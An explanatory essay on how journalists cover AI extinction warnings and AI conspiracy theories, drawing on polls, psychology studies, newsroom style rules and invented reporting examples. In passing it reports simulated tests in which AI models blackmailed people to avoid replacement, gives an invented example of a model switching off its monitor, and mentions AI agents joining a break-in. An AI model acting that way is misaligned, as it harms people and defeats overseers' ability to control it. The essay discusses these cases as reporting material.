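It is hard to guess which way some of these pushed the results. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did. Yet in June 2025, weekly users were much more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on society than a negative one. Using AI may make people more impressed by it, and so both more hopeful and more afraid. Young people also use it more, and they worried more about several other ways the world might end.

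The Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed within two points of that through June 2026. ChatGPT and the first famous warnings both arrived during the rise, so we can't tell from the poll how much each contributed.

Influence can also run the other way, since editors publish more stories about a subject when they see that readers are worried about it.

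A pollster who happened to be polling from 6 to 11 September 2026 could get closer to an answer by comparing people who responded before Coxon's posts with those who responded after. Most slower changes would be the same for both groups. People who respond late to a poll may differ from those who respond early, so the pollster would have to check that the groups were otherwise similar. Even then, the comparison would measure the combined effect of the posts and the news stories.

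### Measuring belief in AI conspiracy theories

Worry about AI appears to be much more common than belief in a secret plot, but psychologists have only recently started to measure such belief. In *Dark future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) developed the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale, a 30-statement questionnaire, by testing it on 788 people in Turkey with an average age of 25.

They divided the participants into two groups. They sorted the 30 statements into five sets by applying exploratory factor analysis to the first group's answers. This method finds statements that people tend to answer in similar ways. The same five sets fitted the second group's answers reasonably well. They also made a short version with one statement from each set.

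This shows that the answers form a consistent pattern, but not that the pattern is conspiracy belief. To check that, Lin and colleagues compared people's scores with measures of anxiety about AI, general belief in conspiracy theories, and anomie, the feeling that society's shared rules have broken down, and found that the scores were related to all three. The link with general conspiracy belief is helpful evidence. The link with anxiety is less helpful, because scores on a list of ordinary worries about AI would also be related to anxiety about AI.

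Whether such a scale measures conspiracy belief depends on the statements it includes. Lin and colleagues trace AI conspiracy theories to discussions of AI that makes its own decisions and might improve itself. AI researchers, including Evan Hubinger, discuss the same possibilities. The four statements below, which are invented and not taken from the scale, show which kinds of claims express conspiracy belief and which do not.

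| Statement | Alleges a secret plot? | Do AI researchers say it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI may one day operate outside anyone's control | No | Yes, many |
| AI may learn to improve itself without human help | No | Yes, though they disagree about how far this could go |
| Governments may use AI to spy on their citizens | No | Yes |
| A hidden group already runs the government through AI | Yes | No, and nobody has produced evidence |

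The first three statements express views that are common among experts. The third is also a common worry among the public. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 75% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would increase the power of surveillance states. Journalists should therefore check how many of the statements involve a plot before they report a conspiracy score.

A questionnaire about AI plots can also miss the opposite theory, that scientists and executives have conspired to invent the danger. Someone who believes this might well score low on both fear of AI and belief in plots by machines or governments. When researchers find that people who fear AI believe more conspiracy theories, the result therefore depends partly on which theories they chose to ask about.

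### Does describing AI as autonomous encourage conspiracy theories?

*Suspicious of AI?*, a 2025 paper in the *British Journal of Social Psychology*, counts two ideas as conspiracy theories: that authorities will use AI to oppress humanity, and that AI itself will do so. The definition matters even more here because the second idea needs no secret plot by powerful people and resembles the loss of control that researchers warn about.

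The paper reports four studies with 1,897 people in total. In the first, a survey of 300 people, those who saw AI as more autonomous and less interdependent with humans believed more of these theories. The next two were experiments with 400 people each, in which the researchers varied how autonomous and how interdependent AI appeared. Greater autonomy and lower interdependence both increased belief. The fourth study repeated the first experiment with 400 Americans and 397 people in China and found the same pattern, along with differences in belief between the countries.

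Most of the results fitted the idea that people see autonomous AI as more threatening to society, and that this sense of threat leads them to believe conspiracy theories. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers varied the autonomy and interdependence of AI, not how threatened people felt.

These experiments are good evidence that a description of AI can change people's suspicions. But part of the change may be sensible, since learning that an AI system acts without supervision is a reason to think it more likely to do harm. To find out whether describing AI as autonomous makes people believe in plots, researchers would need to report answers about authorities separately from answers about AI, and include statements that describe something secret.

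The result also seems to differ from that of Hou and colleagues, who found that human-like verbs such as "think" barely affected people's views on losing control of AI. One possible reason is that the verbs changed only the style, while the descriptions of autonomy changed what readers learned about the system.

Reporters have to mention an AI system's autonomy when that is the news, as it was in the Hugging Face break-in. But these experiments are another reason to explain the part people played, because readers who see how much an AI system depends on people may be less inclined to suspect it of plotting.

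### Threat and the end of the world

The psychologist Qi Zhao has studied how feeling threatened relates to conspiracy thinking in general. VU Amsterdam's *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories* (2026) summarizes this work, including the finding about autonomous AI. That finding appears to come from the same experiments as *Suspicious of AI?*, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Zhao also found that people who believe more strongly in conspiracy theories are more likely to attribute intentions, feelings or conscious motives to AI systems, and either belief could encourage the other.

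Research on natural disasters has found that people who live in higher-risk places are more likely to believe conspiracy theories, but the link is weaker where they trust the government to cope. If the same is true of AI, an article that accurately explains what officials are doing about a danger might make readers less likely to believe theories about what officials are hiding. Nobody has shown this for AI.

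Expecting the world to end is different from believing in a conspiracy. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a study of 1,409 American adults by Matthew Billet and colleagues. The researchers asked how soon people thought the end would come, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much influence they felt they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. Unregulated AI was in the technological category, which only about 280 people would have read about, so the overall results are about global risks in general.

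Nearly a third of participants in a study by Billet's team expected the world to end in their lifetime. The team recruited people from a wide range of religious groups, so the national figure may be different. Those who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, considered the risks more severe. People who expected a divine power to end the world were less willing to support extreme measures to prevent a disaster, such as spending a huge part of the national budget on it.

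This complicates the comparison of AI warnings to religious prophecy. The researchers who give the warnings think people would cause the disaster and could prevent it, not that it should be left to God. The patterns also remained after Billet's team controlled for general conspiracy thinking, so apocalyptic belief isn't simply the same as conspiracy belief. Because the study was a survey, it can't show that beliefs about the end of the world cause people's reactions to particular risks.

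### If frightened people believe more conspiracy theories

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people about AI and finds that 450 are worried about extinction. Of these, 20% believe in a secret AI plot, compared with 10% of the other 550. Worried people are then twice as likely to believe in a plot, and a news outlet might put that in a headline. But 360 of the 450 worried people don't believe in one, and 55 of the 145 people who do aren't worried about extinction.

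The headline would also not show what caused the link. Expert warnings might frighten people into believing in plots. The belief could equally come first, since a person who already thinks a hidden machine runs the government has reason to fear AI. Or people who distrust powerful institutions may be quicker to believe both that companies are building something dangerous and that officials are lying about it. If the questionnaire counts ordinary warnings as conspiracy theories, some of the link will come from asking about the same belief twice.

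To test whether warnings lead people to believe conspiracy theories, researchers could randomly assign people to read an expert's warning or an article on another subject, then ask both groups whether they believe in secret plots.

Even a clear result would not show whether the warnings are right. A warning can make some people believe false things even if it is true, and a false warning does not always affect people's other beliefs. For example, Zhao's disaster research found that people in places with more natural disasters, which are real dangers, believe more conspiracy theories.

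## The rules and habits newsrooms use

Nobody has shown whether reading an expert's warning makes people more likely to believe in secret plots, so editors have to decide what to publish without that evidence and with few written rules. Newsroom policies on AI are mostly about using it. The Associated Press (AP) rules described in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), for example, let reporters use AI for transcription and early research but require a journalist to review the output. There is less guidance on covering AI, and very little of it is about extinction.

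### The AP Stylebook

Many newsrooms outside AP follow its Stylebook, which added a chapter on covering AI in August 2023. Garance Burke, the investigative reporter who led work on the chapter, told Hendrix and Rand in *Choosing Our Words Carefully* (2023) that AP wanted to get journalists beyond a "hype and doom cycle".

Meir writes in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* that AP wants coverage of an AI tool to explain how it works, where people use it, how well it performs, whether anyone regulates it, who makes money from it and whom it may harm. A reporter can answer all these questions about a program that screens job applicants, but hardly any about a superintelligence, because nobody has built one.

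AP's advice on company claims is more useful for reporting warnings. AP tells reporters to beware of far-fetched claims from developers and not to quote a company on the power of its technology without checking the claim. This applies to warnings such as Dario Amodei's about AI agents taking over the internet, because they are also claims about the technology's power. The Stylebook entries in Associated Press' *AI* also advise writers to consider the source's motives when anyone claims to have reached artificial general intelligence.

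The chapter mentions extinction only in its list of pitfalls. One pitfall is focusing entirely on "far-off futures" at the expense of present concerns. Warning against an exclusive focus is reasonable, but calling these futures "far-off" presupposes a timeline that is disputed. Evan Hubinger, for example, was talking about the next ten years. AP also reminds reporters that stories about AI wiping out humanity have been around for decades. That is true, but it doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, since virologists had also warned of a pandemic for decades before 2020.

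In the Reuters Institute's interview *Focus on the humans, not the robots* (2023), Burke recommended returning to basic journalistic questions to avoid an alarmist tone. Burke also suggested finding sources among auditors, academics, regulators and the companies' current and former employees. Reporters who had followed that advice in September 2026 would have quoted other sources in addition to Jacob Coxon's colleagues.

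AP also tells writers not to give AI human characteristics, on the grounds that AI systems have no thoughts or feelings. In its definition of AI, AP states that such systems "are not conscious", which is probably true, but no one can prove it. Reporters can follow the rule without taking a view on consciousness by writing "the agent copied some files" instead of "the agent wanted some files".

The rule doesn't stop reporters from describing a system as autonomous. Roush (2026) reports in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* that the latest edition has a new entry describing AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. That description fits a program that books flights better than it fits the agents that joined the break-in at Hugging Face, because those agents were doing something nobody had asked them to do.

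### Due weight at the BBC

The BBC requires "due impartiality", which means impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the subject, the kind of program and the audience's likely expectations. The BBC states in its guidelines that "false equivalence does not achieve impartiality". Views with less support or weaker evidence don't need the same prominence as others, and journalists may make judgements based on evidence. The current version of the guidelines took effect in September 2025, according to the BBC's *Changes to the Editorial Guidelines following consultation* (2025).

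The BBC wrote these rules for every subject, so its journalists have to work out how to apply them to AI. The principles mention AI only to require that a senior editor take responsibility for the BBC's own use of it.

A claim can also have good evidence but little expert support, as when doctors first blamed stomach ulcers on bacteria. Nobody has strong evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction, so a BBC producer has to rely mainly on how many experts hold each view. By that standard, people who are sure that AI will kill everyone, or sure that it can't, would not need as much prominence as the many researchers in between.

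BBC journalists must also reflect a wide range of views across the BBC's output over time, though not necessarily in every program. A long interview with one worried scientist is therefore acceptable if other programs interview people who disagree. Journalists must avoid endorsing campaigns, so a presenter can explain a proposed ban on superintelligence and the objections to it, but can't support it, however convincing the warning behind it seems.

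### Eighteen pitfalls

*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists mistakes found in press coverage of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan had read more than 50 stories from the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, according to the accompanying blog post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. They found 19 problems in one *New York Times* article about Bakpax, a program for marking schoolwork. The article said the program "teaches itself how to score", but the program compared students' answers with correct ones that people had supplied.

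Kapoor and Narayanan published the list two months before ChatGPT came out, and they were mostly worried about excessive praise. But reporters can make many of the same mistakes when they cover warnings.

| Pitfall | Example from the checklist | The same mistake in a story about AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting a study | An article on machine learning cited a study that never mentions it | Saying that a safety report found we are past the point of no return |
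| Treating company staff as neutral | An article on exam software took almost entirely the seller's perspective | Quoting only a company's own researchers on how dangerous its models are |
| Giving numbers without caveats | "90% accuracy" for a crime-prediction program | "A 10% risk", with no date or outcome |
| Playing down limitations | An expert's main objection came at the end | Mentioning the laboratory in the last paragraph |
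| Labeling critics "skeptics" | A magazine put a linguist's objections under that label | Labeling a worried researcher a "doomer" |

In one item on their list, Kapoor and Narayanan told reporters not to describe AI as acting independently of human supervision or imply that it might soon be able to. This was sensible advice about marking software in 2022, but it is now outdated. A reporter who followed it in July 2026 could not have explained what happened at Hugging Face.

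Another item from Kapoor and Narayanan conflicts with AP's guidance. They think reporters who call AI a "black box" let developers avoid responsibility, while AP's entry on algorithms says developers don't always fully understand the most complex ones. Both have a point, since a company may be unable to explain why its model gave a particular answer and still be responsible for selling the model.

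The blog post mentions extinction only at the end, where it says that wide discussion of it overshadows present problems such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi later found no consistent evidence among readers for this claim, known as the distraction hypothesis.

### Advice written for warnings of extinction

Two weeks after Coxon's resignation, Davila Montenegro, a physicist and science communicator, wrote advice for editors specifically about extinction claims. Davila Montenegro asks them to say in the opening paragraphs whether a claim rests on a laboratory result, an expert's forecast or a hypothetical scenario. The other recommendations are to keep words like "could" in the headline, link to the original source, explain whether a probability is someone's judgement or a model's output, and disclose interests without treating them as proof of insincerity.

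One of Davila Montenegro's examples shows why the kind of evidence matters. In June 2025 Anthropic reported tests of 16 AI models in simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or had conflicting goals, some resorted to blackmail. The researchers had deliberately restricted the harmless options, so the tests revealed a failure worth fixing but did not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. The headline "AI blackmails executive to avoid being replaced" would leave readers thinking there was a real victim unless it included "in a simulation".

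Davila Montenegro also points out that including a date adds another claim. Someone who predicts dangerous AI by 2030 is not necessarily predicting that by then a company will deploy it, the safeguards will fail, or everyone will die. A reporter can ask about each step separately.

The advice about "could" is right but doesn't go far enough, because the word covers tiny risks as well as large ones. Editors should also include the estimated probability, if there is one, and say who estimated it.

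### Experts on call

A reporter with two hours to cover a warning may not know any AI researchers. Britain's Science Media Centre helps by collecting scientists' comments on news stories and sending them to journalists. Its *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* contains comments from ten people on the one-sentence statement of May 2023.

Most of the experts were skeptical. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, saw no existential threat "or any evidence for one". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute thought technology companies were using the idea to distract people from their own decisions. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath wanted the signatories to explain how extinction would happen. Martyn Thomas, a professor of IT, was much more worried. He compared advanced AI to a large number of superintelligent aliens with internet access and thought it prudent to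 treat them as a threat unless someone could prove they weren't.

The centre asked all ten experts to declare their interests, published the eight answers it received and said the other two hadn't replied. Few news reports are as open about whom they quote. But it didn't say how many experts it had approached or how it chose them, so a reporter can't treat the ten as a representative sample. A second service wouldn't necessarily have corrected the balance, since *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, from RMIT University in Australia, offered more skeptics. Judging by Grace and colleagues' October 2023 survey, a reporter who relied on these two services would have underestimated how many experts were worried, though the skeptics may be right.

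Reporters also need to check what experts tell them. Cristianini complained that the statement didn't mention a single scenario. In the same set of comments, Oscar Mendez Maldonado of the University of Surrey praised the document for its realistic warnings about chemical weapons and other misuse. The statement is only 22 words long, so this was easy to check, and Cristianini was right. Mendez Maldonado was probably thinking of other material on the same website.

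Universities still offer comments like these. Mittelstadt and Wachter (October 2026) argued in *Expert Comment* that when AI companies warn about their own technology, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth. Mittelstadt is a professor of data ethics and policy, and Wachter is a professor of technology and regulation. They are good sources on what governments should require of companies, but someone who builds or tests AI would be a better source on whether it could soon improve itself.

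### When an article spreads the falsehood

The best-known guidance on fringe claims is *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), by the media scholar Whitney Phillips. She interviewed about 50 people, mostly journalists, about coverage of far-right extremists and online trolls around the 2016 American election. A false story could spread unchallenged if reporters ignored it, but exposing it brought it to many more people, which was often what its inventors wanted.

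Phillips suggests asking whether a story has reached a tipping point, meaning it has spread beyond the community where it began. Before that point, an article will mostly help the story spread. Afterwards, people are hearing it anyway, and a good article can at least help them see what is wrong with it. She also wants reporters to consider whether the article would benefit the public and whether it could harm anyone.

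An email claiming that a hidden machine runs the government is well short of the tipping point if nobody but its author believes it. The Moltbook screenshots had passed it by the time Elon Musk joined in, and anything the president calls a hoax passes it immediately. Cases in between are harder to judge because reporters spend so much time online. A claim that all their colleagues are discussing may be unknown to most of their readers.

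Editors should apply this test only after deciding that a claim is false or has no evidence behind it. An editor who held back a researcher's warning because it might frighten people would be using a rule about falsehoods to suppress a minority view.

### What reporters say about the job

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who thinks the press has spread panic about AI, asked several AI reporters why the coverage was so extreme. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Matthew Hutson of the *New Yorker* told her that people naturally pay more attention to threatening news. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that congratulating a company on its AI doesn't hold anyone to account. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica blamed a lifetime of films about machines taking over.

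Weiss-Blatt also cites Steve Rose of the *Guardian*, who wrote that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. This is only one pair of articles, and the worst-case article's headline may explain part of the difference, since it quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second.

Much AI coverage has been favorable, despite the appeal of frightening stories. Nielsen cites Canadian research which found that newspapers there treated AI mainly as business news and were generally optimistic about it. Cost probably explains some of this, since press releases are cheap to rewrite and present companies' products favorably. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, argues that shallow or sensational stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers. A newsroom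 that is short of money can therefore end up publishing too much alarm and too much promotion.

Weiss-Blatt recommends that reporters ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the speaker's work. She particularly wants them to mention the rationalist and effective altruist movements and donors such as the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. These are good questions, but she directs them mainly at people who warn about AI, and reporters should also ask them of people who call the danger overblown.

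Reporters still disagreed about the basics in May 2026, when The Objective interviewed several for *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026). Cade Metz recalled being essentially the only person covering AI at the *New York Times* when ChatGPT came out. Jasmine Sun, who writes about AI for *The Atlantic*, had met technology journalists who had never used ChatGPT. A reporter who has never used it would struggle to tell whether a researcher's warning about a new model was plausible.

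Sun thinks more of these journalists should live in San Francisco, since nobody would cover the White House from that far away. Metz, who lives in San Francisco, recommends traveling to places such as Toronto and China, where people see the technology differently. Jay Rosen's complaint that Washington reporters relied too much on insiders supports Metz's advice.

They also disagree about how far to trust executives. Sun thinks Amodei sincerely believes his predictions about job losses, though "that doesn't mean he's right". Ed Zitron, who hosts a podcast critical of the industry and works in public relations, says companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you". Both could be right, because people often believe things that are good for their business. A reporter can ask what evidence Amodei has without first deciding whether he is sincere.

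### Who pays for AI coverage

Specialist reporters are expensive, and some newsrooms let outside organizations pay for them. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism offered journalists ten weeks of training and a nine-month newsroom placement, with stipends of $60,000 to $80,000 and more for senior fellows (*Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, 2025). Earlier hosts included the *Guardian*, Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News.

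In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported on accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics. One of those critics was the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC. Even the Washington Examiner's unfriendly article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, acknowledges that NBC disclosed the connection in its story.

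Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that supporters of faster AI development accuse newsrooms of accepting free labor and favoring an ideology in return. Tarbell replied that attempts to discredit its journalists showed why its funding was so important. That doesn't answer the objection, because critics can have bad motives and still be right about a conflict of interest. Tarbell answers it better on its website, where it says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it chooses fellows for their journalism and knowledge of AI, not their ideology.

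But donors can influence coverage without changing an article. They pay for AI reporters that newsrooms might not otherwise have, and Tarbell selects the candidates. The Tarbell Fellowship announcement on a forum for effective altruists says journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which sounds more like campaigning than reporting. None of this shows that the NBC story was wrong. Disclosing the link was the least NBC could do, and it would have been better to give the story to a reporter whose salary didn't come partly from one of its subjects.

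AI companies also give newsrooms money. In October 2024, Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were paying for a program at five American metropolitan news organizations. Five more, including ProPublica and *The Boston Globe*'s publisher, joined the next year, according to the Lenfest Institute (2025). Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024) reported that OpenAI had already announced a $5 million partnership with the American Journalism Project, which passed money on to 13 newsrooms.

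These grants mostly help newsrooms use AI, for instance to sell advertising or attract subscribers, and don't pay for reporting on it, so the conflict is less direct than the one at NBC. But the money goes to the organization that sets every reporter's budget, and readers of a story about OpenAI are unlikely to know about the grants.

Licensing deals raise the same problem. PopSci's *Associated Press sets its first AI rules for journalists* reports that AP licensed part of its archive to OpenAI about a month before it issued its AI rules in August 2023. AP therefore sells its work to an AI developer, but this didn't obviously soften its guidance, which repeatedly warns reporters against trusting developers. Other publishers have made similar deals without publishing anything that would let readers judge whether they cover the industry too favorably. A publisher suing an AI company over copyright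 has the opposite interest and should disclose that too.

### Which rules researchers have tested

Some of this guidance makes assumptions about how readers react, and researchers have checked a few of them.

| Rule | Evidence about readers |
|---|---|
| Say where most experts stand | Several experiments on climate change and vaccines, mostly encouraging |
| Avoid human-like verbs | An experiment on AI articles, in which the verbs made little or no difference |
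| Avoid menacing robot pictures | One experiment on AI, with no clear effect from pictures alone |
| Don't publicize little-known falsehoods | Experiments on corrections, which found less harm than expected |
| Name the kind of evidence early | None from AI coverage, so it rests on judgement |
| Keep "could" in the headline | None from AI coverage, so it rests on judgement |
| Disclose interests | None from AI coverage, so it rests on judgement |

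An article about an obscure falsehood tells more people about it, but that matters less if they don't believe it. In 2020 the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and two colleagues published three experiments with 1,718 people. A week after reading corrections of false claims that were new to them, participants believed the claims no more than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. A clear debunking is therefore probably safer than Phillips's image of oxygen suggests. However, the participants read the corrections, while many people online read only the headline. An article can also reward a hoaxer with attention even if it convinces nobody.

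Rules about accuracy don't need this kind of test. A headline that turns Hubinger's ten-year estimate into a four-year one is wrong whether or not it frightens readers. But testing would be useful for learning whether the word "could" makes readers calmer, or whether disclosing a researcher's shares makes them dismiss a sincere warning. News sites already test different headlines to see which gets more clicks. They could add a short quiz at the end of the article to see which one readers understand.

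### Two invented claims

In an invented example, a researcher called Maria Vance leaves the AI company Norvane and posts that AI could wipe out humanity by 2032, putting the chance at 15%. That evening an anonymous account replies that her resignation is a distraction and that a Norvane system has secretly been setting the country's interest rates since January.

| Step | Vance's warning | The interest-rate claim |
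|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | On the phone, Vance says she tested models for two years, still owns shares and saw no wrongdoing | The account doesn't reply, and Norvane and the central bank deny the claim |
| Evidence | Her own estimate, plus a published laboratory test in which a model switched off a program monitoring it | A screenshot, which turns out to come from a demonstration on Norvane's website |
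| Weight | More worried than most AI researchers, but far from alone | No support from experts and nothing that others can check |
| Headline | Ex-Norvane researcher puts risk of human extinction from AI at 15% by 2032 | None for now |

The reporter can't make much of the denials, since people involved in a plot would deny it too. Finding the source of the screenshot is much more useful. For Vance's story, the reporter also calls a former colleague who is less worried and a scientist with no connection to Norvane, and asks both how much the laboratory test shows. The article could begin like this:

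> A researcher who left the AI company Norvane last month estimates a 15% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2032. The figure is Maria Vance's personal judgement, and most AI researchers gave lower estimates in a 2023 survey that set no deadline. Vance, who still owns shares in Norvane, also pointed to a laboratory test in which one of the company's models switched off a program monitoring it.

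The headline "Whistleblower reveals AI will end humanity in 2032" would be inaccurate, though it would probably attract more readers. Vance made a forecast and did not expose any wrongdoing or reveal anything. She said "could", not "will", and she thinks humanity will most likely survive.

The anonymous post has 300 views, so the reporter saves the screenshot and writes nothing. Two days later an equally invented senator, Paul Drey, repeats the claim on television, and worried customers start calling their banks. The claim has now passed Phillips's tipping point. The headline could be "No evidence that AI sets interest rates, despite senator's claim", and the article could begin with what is true:

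> Nine officials set the country's interest rates, and the central bank publishes how each of them votes. Senator Paul Drey said on Tuesday that an AI system had secretly been setting the rates since January, but the screenshot he held up comes from a demonstration on a company's website.

The reporter leaves Vance out of this second article. She had nothing to do with the claim about interest rates, and mentioning her could lead readers to think that her warning was part of the same fantasy or that a researcher believed the claim.
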